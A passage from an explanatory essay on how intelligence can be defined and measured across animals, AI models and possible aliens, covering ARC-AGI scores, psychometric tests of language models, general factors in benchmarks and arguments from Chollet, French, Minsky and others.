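generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience).

Generalisation difficulty is how much of the solution an agent could not have obtained by learning only what worked in training. Like priors and experience, it is measured as a share of the information in the shortest solution. If two agents with priors of 0.1 reach the same standard on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.6, the one that needed 0.2 of experience has a fraction of 0.6 / (0.1 + 0.2) = 2, and the one that needed 0.5 has a fraction of 0.6 / (0.1 + 0.5) = 1. The full formula averages over many tasks and ways of training. It relies on Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can calculate it exactly.

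Unlike the goal-achievement definition, this definition gives little credit for instincts. A foal can walk within hours of birth with hardly any practice, but it was born with nearly all of the skill. The definition also explains why an old chess program seems less intelligent than a child who learns the rules in an afternoon, even if the program would win every game.

Chollet saw no point in measuring intelligence over all possible tasks. He accepted from the no-free-lunch theorems that a learner does well only on problems it suits, and he regarded human intelligence as specialised too. For example, people are very good at looking at a map of cities and drawing a short route that visits them all. When researchers asked for the longest route instead, people did worse than a rule that always goes to the farthest unvisited city. The two problems are almost the same mathematically, but only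 finding a short route resembles anything our ancestors needed to do.

If every intelligence is specialised, a comparison makes sense only within some range of tasks and between agents with similar priors. Nobody can remove a person's priors, so Chollet proposed listing them and designing tests that need no others. He took the list from psychologists' work on "core knowledge", which infants seem to be born with or acquire very early. It includes simple counting and geometry, and the ideas that objects persist when out of sight and that some things pursue goals. A test built this way openly favours minds like ours, but Chollet thought a test presented as unbiased would still have such a bias, only hidden.

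### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet's test, now known as ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids in which a rule, such as filling in every enclosed shape, turns the first grid into the second. The test taker has to find the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so remembering old answers doesn't help. Its successor, ARC-AGI-2, requires several steps of reasoning per puzzle, and people need about five minutes for each one, compared with 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1.

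*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the third version, a set of small video games made by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded. The foundation never tells players the rules or the aim, and it avoids numbers, letters and conventions such as green for "go". People must be able to solve each game in about 20 minutes. The score depends on how many moves a player needs compared with people who are also seeing the game for the first time.

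AI systems have now all but solved the three tests. The early scores below come from the foundation's paper, and the later ones, all for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, from ARC Prize's *Results*:

| Test | Early score | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | About 20%, best competition entry of 2020 | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | 24%, best competition entry of 2025 | 95.8% |
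| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | Below 1%, leading AI models in March 2026 | 100% |

An ARC-AGI-3 score depends heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. In July 2026 an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 7.8%. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that scores tripled when the model could keep its reasoning and summarise what it could no longer keep in full. ARC Prize replied that a standard set-up, without any company's special settings, makes comparisons fair.

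The foundation now reports scores with both kinds of harness, and the order of the models can reverse between them. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scores 100% in the main list of results but 70.3% with the standard harness, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 97.7% and 81.2%. Bitterman's fish had the same problem with their apparatus. If the aim is to measure how well a model can think, a harness that makes it forget its reasoning after each move is a contextual variable, since human players remember theirs. But if each company supplies its own memory system, part of the difference between two scores may come from the memory systems. Asking which score belongs to the model itself may be like asking how well someone remembers things without deciding whether she may take notes.

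*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, September 2026) compares the previous version of the model with about 500 members of the public. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the typical successful player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It kept notes in a private shorthand about where objects were and how they interacted, and used them to plan sequences of moves. Once the best models understand a game, they usually play it about as efficiently as people do, although ARC Prize had expected people to stay more efficient even after AI could finish the games.

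By this measure, the model learns unfamiliar games more efficiently than most people. It is harder to say whether it is more intelligent by Chollet's definition, because ARC-AGI-3 counts only moves. A model can think for any length of time between moves, and the run that scored 99.9% cost nearly $19,000. People received about $13 for each game they attempted, and the foundation estimates that the electricity to power a brain for one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent. People used far less energy than the model but needed far more moves. The comparison therefore depends on which resources somebody decides to count, which was also a problem for the definition of intelligence as success divided by resources.

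The test also leaves out most of the experience that belongs in the denominator of Chollet's fraction. A language model is trained on more text than a person could read in thousands of lifetimes, and developers can generate millions of practice puzzles. The foundation found signs of such practice in its earlier tests. While solving a puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 referred to colours by the code numbers that ARC-AGI uses, although nobody had told it the code or the name of the test. Keeping the official games secret and unlike any others limits the problem, but it doesn't measure how much the model's training helped. Human players also have decades of experience and whatever abilities they inherited through evolution. Chollet's fraction is still a good account of what a fair test should control for, but nobody has calculated it for humans or models.

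The foundation said in advance that a perfect score would not prove that a system had human-level general intelligence. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of claims about AI, agrees. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he calls the result impressive but asks how robust the model's ability is outside games with fixed rules. The foundation plans a fourth test for early 2027, which Faisal says will focus on inventing new ideas. Each version tests something that people still do better, so the series tracks the remaining gap between people and machines. It was never meant to reveal abilities in which machines had passed people long before. A series designed by machines to measure where people still lag behind them would look very different.

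### A virtual animal laboratory

Animal psychologists have spent a century designing tests for subjects that can't follow instructions, and some of these tests can be given to programs. In 2019 Matthew Crosby and colleagues launched Animal-AI, a simulated arena with walls, ramps, transparent barriers and balls that stand for food. The program sees the arena from ground level and can only move and turn. The tasks copy well-known animal experiments and include reaching food behind a transparent barrier and looking for food that has rolled out of sight. Competitors could train their programs on the objects in the arena but didn't know the tests in advance.

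In 2022 Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues compared 30 of the competition's programs with 52 children aged six to ten, who played the same tasks on a screen. The programs found their way to visible food about as well as the children. The children did much better at taking detours, working out where food must be by ruling out other places, and remembering food they could no longer see. Both groups did badly at tasks that required tools.

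These programs are now very old for AI, so their scores are weak evidence of what machines can do in 2026. The method is still useful because the pattern of failures can show why a program fails. For example, a program that has learned only to approach anything the colour of food will do well until the food disappears, but a single total score would hide this. After seeing where a program fails, the experimenter can change one feature at a time, as Colombo and Scarf did with pigeons.

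Crows and rats can't easily take the virtual tests, so any comparison with them assumes that a task on a screen is equivalent to one in a cage. The two may not be equivalent, because an animal can smell food behind a wall, feel a barrier with its whiskers and get hungry, while the children already knew how video games work. Animal-AI replaces human puzzles with problems that many species face, but most of them suit animals that walk on the ground and find food by sight.

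### Neutral tests and useful tests

Even a test with neutral content needs a way for the test taker to see the problems and respond. *On the universality of cognitive tests* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2013) gives the example of the physicist Stephen Hawking, who could barely move and would have been at a severe disadvantage on a conventional intelligence test. A fair tester would have let him answer through his speech equipment, which she could do because she knew that he could hear, understood English and controlled a few muscles in his face. Adapting a test is much harder when nobody knows what the agent can sense or what it wants.

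The same problem affects the content of tests. Good and Evil assumes very little about the player, and lecturers and a simple algorithm scored the same on it. ARC-AGI assumes a good deal about how people see the world, and it has been far more useful for tracking AI progress. Neutral tests leave out the knowledge, senses and interests that make some agents better than others at most of what they do. Tests that include them measure differences that matter to somebody, but they are built around one kind of agent. That is a problem for a biologist comparing octopuses with crows, but not for a company choosing an AI assistant.

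Hernández-Orallo's own work has moved towards usefulness. The original C-Test measured difficulty on a minimal computer with no built-in knowledge of the world. In his 2026 version, the reference machine is a language model, and a "program" is an instruction in ordinary language. An instruction counts as short if the model assigns its wording a high probability, so the measure treats rules familiar from human culture as simpler. The new test can include questions too hard for any existing model, because the tester starts from the rule and checks that it gives the right answer. When he gave a first set of questions to twelve language models, they did worse on the ones his measure rated as harder (a correlation of −0.79 between difficulty and success).

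This settles the choice of reference machine by openly preferring one that has learned from people. Hernández-Orallo gives the example of the series Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro. The rule is to go clockwise around the Mediterranean, which is a short instruction for anyone who has seen a map. An octopus, however good at finding patterns, would have no way of knowing that the next answer is Albania.

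## Do human standards of intelligence apply to AI systems?

Unlike an octopus, a language model can take an IQ test, because it can read the questions, has absorbed a great deal of human knowledge, and can write its answers in the form the tester wants. Researchers have therefore given language models IQ tests, school exams and personality questionnaires designed for people. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, compare this to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where the monitor may show a number but a reading of zero would not mean that the robot is dead.

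### The same score for different reasons

Suppose an IQ test has a vocabulary part and a part with shape puzzles, each worth 30 points. People of average ability get 15 on each part, and every extra 15 points of IQ go with about 5 more points on both. A person and a program take the test:

| | Vocabulary | Puzzles | Total | IQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 20 | 20 | 40 | 115 |
| Program | 30 | 10 | 40 | 115 |

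The person is somewhat above average at whatever the two parts have in common. The program has a perfect vocabulary because its training text included several dictionaries, but it is worse than most people at the puzzles. No single level of ability explains its scores, since 30 on vocabulary suggests an IQ of 145 and 10 on puzzles suggests 85. If the tester adds a third part on arithmetic, she can expect the person to score about 20, but she can't predict the program's score from its IQ.

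Measurement invariance is the condition that a test measures the same thing in the same way in two groups. Sühr and colleagues explain it with a standard model of how somebody's score on one item of a test, *X*, depends on the trait that the test is meant to measure, *ξ*:

*X* = *α* + *λξ* + *ε*.

Here *α* is the score of someone with average ability (where *ξ* is zero), *λ* is how much the score rises with ability, and *ε* is chance. The test is invariant if people and programs with the same ability have the same chances of getting each score on each item, so once we know a test taker's ability, learning that it is a program should not change our prediction of its scores.

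A weaker condition requires only that *λ* be the same in both groups. Suppose every program gets 10 extra points for vocabulary because of the dictionaries. A 5-point gap between two programs then still means the same as a 5-point gap between two people, but nobody can use the scores to compare a program with a person. If even the weaker condition fails, either the test is flawed or the trait differs between the two groups.

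Checking any of this requires a group of models, because *α* and *λ* describe how scores vary within a group. Sühr and colleagues point out that there is no agreement on what that group should be. One public leaderboard lists about 4,500 language models, but many of them are modified versions of a few originals, so treating them as 4,500 separate subjects would overstate the size and variety of the sample.

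### What the checks have found

Most checks so far concern personality tests. People taking these tests rate statements about themselves from 1 to 5, including opposites such as being talkative and being quiet. According to *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), an earlier study of three language models found that they tended to agree with both, by up to 1.5 points on the scale. Their answers also didn't group into the five traits found in people's answers.

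A model that gives the same answer to every question can have average scores like those of a fairly ordinary person. If it answers 4 to both "talkative" and "quiet", the tester reverses the second answer to a 2, and the average is 3. In one large human sample, the averages for the five personality traits ran from 2.89 to 3.66.

There is less evidence about intelligence tests. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, describes a study in which top reasoning models of the time, such as OpenAI's o3, were as accurate as people but often relied on shortcuts that the test's designers hadn't intended. For example, if the rule in a puzzle is to remove the tallest shape, and the tallest shape happens to be on the left in every example, a model might learn to remove the shape on the left. The study is the most direct evidence that people and models can get the same score for different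 reasons.

*The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that every model it tested got full marks on a test of acquired knowledge. Because those scores do not vary between models, they cannot yield correlations to compare with those found among people. The paper also presents as a theorem that any general factor in language models has nothing in common with human *g*, but it does not prove this.

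A failed check doesn't show that models lack the trait. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) argues that the method may be at fault, and that researchers may need to redesign the test for models rather than give up on the trait. Similarly, pigeons seemed unable to match new stimuli until experimenters changed the training.

A test can also fail to measure the same thing in different models. MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions for language models, has 1,763 questions about law and 303 about chemistry. If a developer trains a model on legal texts and its law score rises by 10 percentage points, the model gains about 176 correct answers. Its chemistry score would have to rise by 58 percentage points to add as many. Sühr and colleagues find it absurd to say that extra legal training has raised the model's general intelligence, though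 its higher total score would suggest this.

### One dimension among many models

Despite these problems, models that do well on one benchmark (a standard set of test questions for AI) usually do well on others. In 2024, Ilić and Gignac analysed 591 language models on 12 benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that the average correlation between these benchmarks was 0.73. This is about four times the average that Poirier and colleagues found between tests of animals. A general factor accounted for about 66% of the variation in the models' scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a general factor that accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on 10 benchmarks.

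Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found the strongest single factor, but in the smallest sample. Among the 19 models that had scores on each of five benchmarks, one factor accounted for 90% of the variation, compared with 40% to 60% in typical human studies. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) also found a single factor, but cites earlier work that found three, for reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling.

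Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, go further and put models and benchmarks on the same scale. Benchmarks go out of date quickly, so an old model and a new one may never have taken the same test. But if a third model has taken both the old model's tests and the new model's, it can link the two. Ho and colleagues give each model a capability, *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *α*. The model's expected score is

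1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the slope is 2, a model with a capability of 1.5 should score about 73% on a benchmark of difficulty 1 and about 27% on one of difficulty 2. A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit the known scores. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations.

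The resulting order mostly matches the experience of people who use the models. The capability estimates also predict how long a task each model can complete (measured by the time a person would need), which is not one of the benchmarks. They account for 85% of the variation in task length on a logarithmic scale, compared with about 62% for a typical single benchmark. This check is reasonable but weaker than it looks, because almost any two measures of AI ability have risen together over the years.

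The units are harder to interpret. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, but this doesn't make GPT-5 about 1.7 times as capable, because the scale's zero is arbitrary, as it is in Celsius. Zero is the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old benchmark about the meaning of sentences. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that even equal gaps on such a scale may not be equal differences in ability, for much the same reason that equal gaps in IQ may not be.

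The scale also doesn't include people yet. Ho and colleagues estimated each benchmark's difficulty from models' scores. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) warns that with methods like this, a different group of test takers can change all the estimates. For example, repeating a long page word for word is easy for a model that has the page in its input but very hard for most people who have just read it. Adding people to the data could therefore change which benchmarks count as hard.

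### Why models rise together

A general factor can appear among models even if their abilities have nothing to do with each other. Suppose that two developers each release a model every three years, and that one always concentrates on coding and the other on law:

| Year | Coding specialist: coding and law scores | Law specialist: coding and law scores |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 30 and 10 | 10 and 30 |
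| 2023 | 60 and 40 | 40 and 60 |
| 2026 | 90 and 70 | 70 and 90 |

In any one year, the model that is better at coding is worse at law. But across all six models, coding and law scores have a correlation of 0.71, because the later models are better at both. A researcher who ignored the dates would find a single factor accounting for 86% of the variation.

Krakauer tested this explanation by removing the steady improvement over time from each benchmark's scores. The main factor's share of the variation fell from 90% to 77%, so improvement over time explains only part of that share. On four benchmarks, one factor accounted for 92% of the variation among the eight models released from March 2023 to March 2024, and 64% among the four released after September 2024. Krakauer suggests that models are becoming more specialised, but with only four models, chance alone can easily produce a figure of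 that size.

Models released on the same day can still differ in size and in the computing power used to train them. Sühr and colleagues suggest that benchmarks may together measure little more than these differences. Similarly, larger supermarkets tend to stock more kinds of both cheese and soap, so the two numbers correlate across shops, even though stocking cheese doesn't help a shop stock soap. Language models also learn from much the same internet text, and their developers all try to improve their scores on the same well-known benchmarks.

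Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" one, a single ability produces success at very different tasks, so a developer who improves it gets a model that is better at everything. In the "contingent" one, models have many unrelated abilities, and developers invest in each of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. It is similarly unclear whether human *g* is a common cause of performance on different tests or only an index of it.

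In Epoch AI's own data, the main factor accounts for about half of the variation. A second, much weaker factor separates models that are good at using computers to carry out tasks, but relatively bad at vision and advanced mathematics, from models with the opposite pattern. This factor is called "Claudiness" because the models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on coding, and the improvement apparently didn't carry over to mathematics. Epoch AI treats this as slight evidence for the contingent world.

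AI researchers can get better evidence than psychologists can by taking two copies of a model, training one on a single skill, and seeing which other skills improve. If months of extra chess training also made a model better at law, chemistry and planning a journey, the deep explanation would become much more plausible.

### Uneven abilities

A strong general factor is compatible with large gaps between a model's strengths and weaknesses. OpenAI studied how often its coding agents (programs that carry out computing tasks on their own) could finish its researchers' tasks without help, and its *Research acceleration* (2026) calls the result a "jagged frontier". The agents succeeded an estimated 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success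 Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

On their own, these numbers don't show that agents and people are relatively good and bad at different things. People may also find it easier to watch a training run than to write that kind of code. OpenAI's breakdown of tasks by how long a person would need partly accounts for this. Agents completed 46% of tasks that take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that take four to eight. To show that agents' abilities are uneven by human standards, a researcher would have to compare their results on different kinds of task that take people equally long.

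The gaps also change quickly. In March 2026, seven months before those measurements, the agents had completed 23% of the shorter tasks and 13% of the longer ones. A list of things AI does badly is therefore a poor guide to what it will do badly a year later, though there may still be some things it does badly at any given time.

AI systems' abilities are uneven, so it is risky to use one test as a stand-in for others. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) compared models' scores on the ARC-AGI puzzles with their rankings on LMArena, where users vote for the better of two answers. Users often preferred the model with the lower ARC-AGI score, so a company that chose a chatbot by that score could easily get one its users like less. This doesn't show that ARC-AGI is a bad test of intelligence, since users may prefer an answer for its tone.

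### Strange intelligence

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, think we should expect uneven abilities from minds so different from ours. They call an intelligence familiar to the extent that it works and behaves like ours, and strange to the extent that it doesn't. A dog's intelligence is fairly familiar and an octopus's is less so. AI is stranger than either because it has no evolutionary history, no body that needs food, and a very different structure.

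A strange intelligence can fail in ways that seem ridiculous to us. Researchers can make an image-recognition program mistake one object for another by changing a photograph too slightly for people to notice. Critics have taken such mistakes as proof that the program never understood what it was looking at. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that the program may be responding consistently to real patterns that people can't see. People fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. By the same reasoning, a high IQ score doesn't show that a program has the other abilities that usually come with a high IQ in people.

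Their main argument is that intelligence has no single correct measure. They define intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, but add that an agent must achieve its goals by using information. To turn this into one number, somebody would have to divide everything an agent might do into types of task and decide how much each type counts. If one scheme gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, another that is about equally plausible will give a very different result, and nothing in the world makes either correct. People look very capable when judged on things that people do, but we can't sense electric fields in water, as some fish can, or calculate a hundred digits of pi in our heads.

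Legg and Hutter's formula has much the same problem with its reference machine, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right that nobody has solved it. They are less convincing when they cite Howard Gardner to suggest that human skills are only poorly correlated, because people's scores on practically all mental tests correlate positively. They also say that a single number loses a lot of information to the extent that abilities don't correlate. Abilities correlate very strongly among language models, so using a single number to compare two of them loses fairly little information, though it would lose much more in a comparison between a language model and a dog.

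Someone who believes in superintelligence can reply that she doesn't need a weighting. Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance "in virtually all domains of interest". A system that beats people at every task ranks first under any weights, and one that beats them at nearly every task ranks first under most weights. For example, if a system leads a person by 10 points on 97 of 100 tasks and trails by 50 points on the other three, its average is 8.2 points higher when all tasks count equally. Those three tasks then make up 3% of the total, and they would have to make up more than a sixth for the person to score higher.

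This reply succeeds against the claim that no comparison between a strange mind and a familiar one can be definite. Chilson and Schwitzgebel nearly concede this when they say that chess programs are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure. But the reply depends on how the tasks are listed. If "using your hands" were split into tying shoelaces, peeling an orange, threading a needle and a thousand other tasks, the system would no longer win at nearly everything. "Of interest" also means of interest to humans. That is sensible if we want to know whether a machine could replace human workers or outwit a government, since the tasks that matter are then human ones, but it doesn't justify the ranking from the standpoint of a species with other interests, such as dolphins.

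Chilson and Schwitzgebel also predict that people will probably keep some advantages for as long as our minds are built differently from AI. This doesn't follow from the argument about weights, because a machine could be very strange and still beat us at everything on our list.

### Two human yardsticks

Many AI companies say they are trying to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which usually means AI that can do most of what people can do with their minds. To make this more precise, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues defined AGI in 2025 as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They took their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of correlations between human test scores. The theory has *g* at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and visual processing below it, and many narrow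 skills at the bottom.

Hendrycks and colleagues test ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of the total. GPT-4 and GPT-5, both now old models, scored 27% and 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories, because it couldn't keep learning from one conversation to the next. The separate scores are more useful than the total. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% overall and still have something like amnesia.

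The definition is explicitly based on humans, but it assumes that human categories suit machines. Krakauer's results give some reason to doubt this. After removing the general factor, he found that models' scores on school arithmetic correlated with their scores on coding, while their scores on competition mathematics correlated with their scores on advanced science. A psychologist would probably have grouped the two kinds of mathematics together. The sample was only 19 models, so the pattern may not hold up, but this kind of evidence would show whether a theory of human abilities also describes AI.

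Even the names of the abilities can mislead. Joseph Chen (2026) points out in *On the universal definition of intelligence* that a computer's memory can be full or expanded, but we can't say the same of a person's. A language model remembers facts from its training, the text of the current conversation, and any notes its software lets it keep. It isn't obvious which of these corresponds to a person's memory of last Tuesday. Weighting the abilities equally is also a choice. Because each ability has a maximum of 10%, a system gets no extra credit for being a thousand times better than a person at one of them.

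Philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues used a less demanding standard in a 2026 commentary in *Nature*, and concluded that AI already has human-level intelligence. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* summarises their argument. General intelligence has no exact threshold, but some cases are clear, such as people, who have it, and pocket calculators, which don't. We judge whether other people understand us by what they say and do, not by looking inside their heads, and we become more confident as they solve more kinds of problem. The best language models meet the same standard, they argue, because they perform at the level of human experts in many fields, and we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

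Eddy Chen and colleagues also answer several objections. They argue that a language model can be intelligent without setting its own goals, because the Oracle of Delphi would count as intelligent even if it spoke only when asked a question. They argue that it doesn't need a body either, because we would call an alien intelligent if we knew it only by radio.

Philosophers who commented on *Daily Nous* were mostly unconvinced. Daniel Story noticed that the commentary first defines general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, but later treats requiring tasks that involve movement as a human-centred bias. If the standard is what humans can do, it is hard to see why requiring such tasks is a bias. Will Conner objected that general intelligence may require forming new goals in new situations, and that the oracle example doesn't address this.

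Tim Maudlin raised Block's machine with all the answers, but he also argued that the strength of evidence depends on what else we know. In a grocery shop, a quick look is enough to tell you that something is a peach. It would no longer be enough if you knew that many people had spent years making things that look like peaches. When a person answers a hard question, we also know that she has a human brain and learned roughly as we did, which supports the conclusion that she is intelligent. We don't have the same knowledge about a language model, so Maudlin thinks it is sensible, not prejudiced, to treat the same answer as weaker evidence of intelligence.

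This is essentially the argument for measurement invariance, applied to everyday judgement. If a woman passes the bar exam, we can assume that she won't invent court cases, although the exam doesn't test for it. We can't assume the same of an AI. Sühr and colleagues mention three lawyers whom an American judge penalised for citing cases that an AI had made up. Maudlin's point weakens the evidence from a model's exam result but doesn't remove it. A tester can directly test the model for the things she would take for granted in a person, and as models pass more of these tests, the evidence from their exam results gets closer in strength to the evidence from a person's.

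### Idealised humans and unfair tests

The two standards disagree partly because they are based on different kinds of human. Few real people would get full marks on all ten abilities in Hendrycks and colleagues' definition. Henry Molaison, who lost the ability to form lasting new memories after a brain operation in 1953, would have scored close to zero on one of them. He could still hold a conversation, and his IQ was above average. Nobody doubted that he had general intelligence, which suggests that we hold people to a lower standard than the definition sets for machines.

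The philosopher Cameron Buckner thinks researchers often compare animals and machines with imagined people who are more rational and reliable than real ones, a mistake he calls "anthropofabulation". For instance, photographs altered to fool machines can also mislead people, though they are supposed to fool only machines. In 2018 Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues showed such photographs to people for less than a tenth of a second, and the people made more of the mistakes the alterations were meant to cause. They would do much better with more time, so people and programs do differ, but by less than the usual comparison suggests. Buckner advises testing real people under the same conditions as the machine and counting their errors too.

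Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf, also philosophers, describe two further ways in which testers can be unfair to language models. One is to overlook a cause of failure that is unrelated to the ability being tested, which is the problem of contextual variables again. An earlier study had found that language models were worse than people at sentences with several nested clauses, such as "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are old." But only the people had received instructions and practice. When Andrew Lampinen gave large models a short prompt with a few examples, they did better than the people had.

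If testers can always blame a failure on the prompt, claims about what models can do become as hard to refute as Macphail's claim about vertebrates. The problem is less serious for models than for fish, because an experimenter can give the same model thousands of different prompts in an afternoon without fatigue or memory of earlier prompts affecting the results. If the model fails on all of them, the prompt is probably not to blame.

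It is also unfair to conclude that a model can't really solve a problem because it solves it in an unfamiliar way. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small neural network had learned to add numbers that wrap around, as hours do on a clock. It turned the numbers into angles and combined them with trigonometry. Children don't learn to add this way, but the method gives the right answer for every pair of numbers the network can receive, including pairs it never saw in training. By contrast, removing the shape on the left because it has always been the tallest fails when the tallest shape is somewhere else.

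## Can a definition drawn from life on Earth apply to alien minds?

In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, French (1990) imagines a Nordic island where seagulls are the only animals that fly. Two philosophers there try to define flying. They reject moving through the air, because a thrown pebble does that; staying up, because clouds and kites do that; and having wings and feathers, because penguins have both. They give up on a definition and devise a Seagull Test, in which they track a real seagull on one radar screen and an inventor's machine on another. If they can never tell which is which, they agree that the machine flies. If they can, they draw no conclusion.

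A bullet or a soap bubble would rightly fail the test, but so would a bat, a hummingbird or a helicopter. French's real subject is the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, which a machine passes if an interrogator who exchanges typed messages with it and with a person can't tell them apart. French argues that this test detects only human intelligence. He describes somebody exactly like us except that her eyes are on her knees. Her experience of bicycles, crowded corridors and long trousers would differ from ours, and so would the links between her ideas. A careful interrogator could therefore pick her out, even though nobody thinks the position of a person's eyes has anything to do with intelligence.

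French also expected that no machine could pass the Turing test without experiencing the world as people do. Language models haven't lived as people do, but they have learned many human associations from text. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people chat for five minutes with both a person and GPT-4.5, which was instructed to act like a particular kind of person. The participants took the model for the human 73% of the time. French's prediction seems to have failed, at least for short conversations. His main point still holds, because passing the test shows only that a machine resembles us.

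A single example can lead to a general concept, but only if somebody finds the theory behind it. The islanders could study seagulls and discover that the birds' wings push air down and the air pushes the wings up. This explanation of flight also covers bats and helicopters, and it excludes the pebble, which nothing holds up, and the balloon, which floats because it is lighter than the air around it. Without the theory, the islanders can't tell which features matter, because every flyer they know is alive, has two wings and eats fish.

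French thinks that intelligence comes in degrees. He ranks spiders lowest, followed by sparrows, dogs, monkeys, eight-year-olds and adults. But his defense of treating intelligence as a continuum depends on all these animals having essentially the same neural mechanisms. An alien probably wouldn't have them, so his argument gives no reason to think that the ranking extends to aliens.

### Ideas that aliens might share

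Minsky (1985) argues in *Communication with Alien Intelligence* that we could talk to intelligent aliens if they wanted to cooperate, because they would think in some of the same ways we do.

Minsky's first argument is that every problem-solver has limited space, time and materials, and has to manage them. If a scene has 50 features, each either present or absent, there are about a quadrillion possible scenes. A creature that remembered only whole scenes would almost never encounter the same one twice, so it couldn't learn from experience. But a creature that divides scenes into objects can learn something about rivers in one valley and use it in the next. He thinks aliens will need symbols for objects, causes and goals for the same reason, and will also need to break hard problems into easier ones.

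Minsky's second argument is that some ideas have no simple alternatives. He and his student Daniel Bobrow set out to list all possible computer programs, beginning with the shortest sets of rules. Most of the first few thousand stopped, erased their data or repeated the same steps forever. The few that did anything interesting all counted, by repeatedly making a string of symbols one longer. Minsky concludes that any mind that develops by trying out simple processes will find counting long before it finds an alternative.

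Arithmetic is also hard to change in small ways. If we leave out the number 4 and make 2 + 2 equal 5, then 5 has to be even, 7 has to be even too, and once everything is consistent again, we have only renamed the old numbers. If we decide instead that 139 and 145 are the same number, then 6 equals 0 and 4 + 5 equals 3. Mathematicians have uses for such systems, but they don't work for counting objects such as sheep.

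Minsky calls his arguments "very weak". He says they may apply only to the early stages of a mind's development, and that complicated ideas can have many alternatives. As with Legg and Hutter's formula, the results also depend on the choice of computer, and Minsky and Bobrow looked at only one kind. Counting is so basic that it would probably turn up early on most simple machines. We can be less confident about the other ideas on his list, such as utility and trade, which he didn't find in the experiment.

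### Science under the ice

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher is much less optimistic. In *Extraterrestrial Science*, he argues that science results from an interaction between nature and the creatures that investigate it. Even if nature is the same everywhere, investigators have different bodies, senses and societies, which affect what they look for and what they find. He thinks we should presume that we couldn't understand the science of remote aliens, just as we couldn't understand the human science of the remote future.

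Intelligent creatures in an ocean under ten kilometres of ice would never see a star, so they might know a great deal about pressure, currents and sound but have no astronomy. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought that aliens would share our physics because the same laws hold everywhere. IAI's *Aliens might not have the same physics as us* points out that this also assumes everyone discovers those laws.

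Aliens could also discover the same facts as us and describe them in other terms. *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* (2026) suggests that their science might make the same predictions as ours and still be unrecognisable. In a mild example from human physics, a physicist can calculate the path of a thrown ball from the forces on it at each moment, or can compare whole paths and use a quantity called the action to pick out the right one. Both methods give the same path, but a student who had learned only one might take a while to see that the other describes the same motion.

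Even the claim that aliens would share our mathematics may have little content. *On Math, Matter and Mind* points out that we would decide which parts of an alien culture to call mathematics. If we pick the parts that look like ours, they are bound to match. We can avoid this problem by testing whether the match predicts anything. If the first half of an alien message looks like a list of prime numbers, and that guess correctly predicts the second half, the resemblance is not only a result of what we chose to compare.

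Minsky and Rescher disagree less than they seem to. Aliens could count as we do and still have a physics that no human could follow, because counting, unlike physics, is about as simple as an idea can be. Dornhaus draws a similar distinction between abilities in *Aliens Are Likely to Be Smart But Not “Intelligent”*, arguing that life elsewhere may well produce good problem-solvers that learn, use tools and predict one another's behaviour, without producing anything with self-awareness and cognitive abilities like ours.

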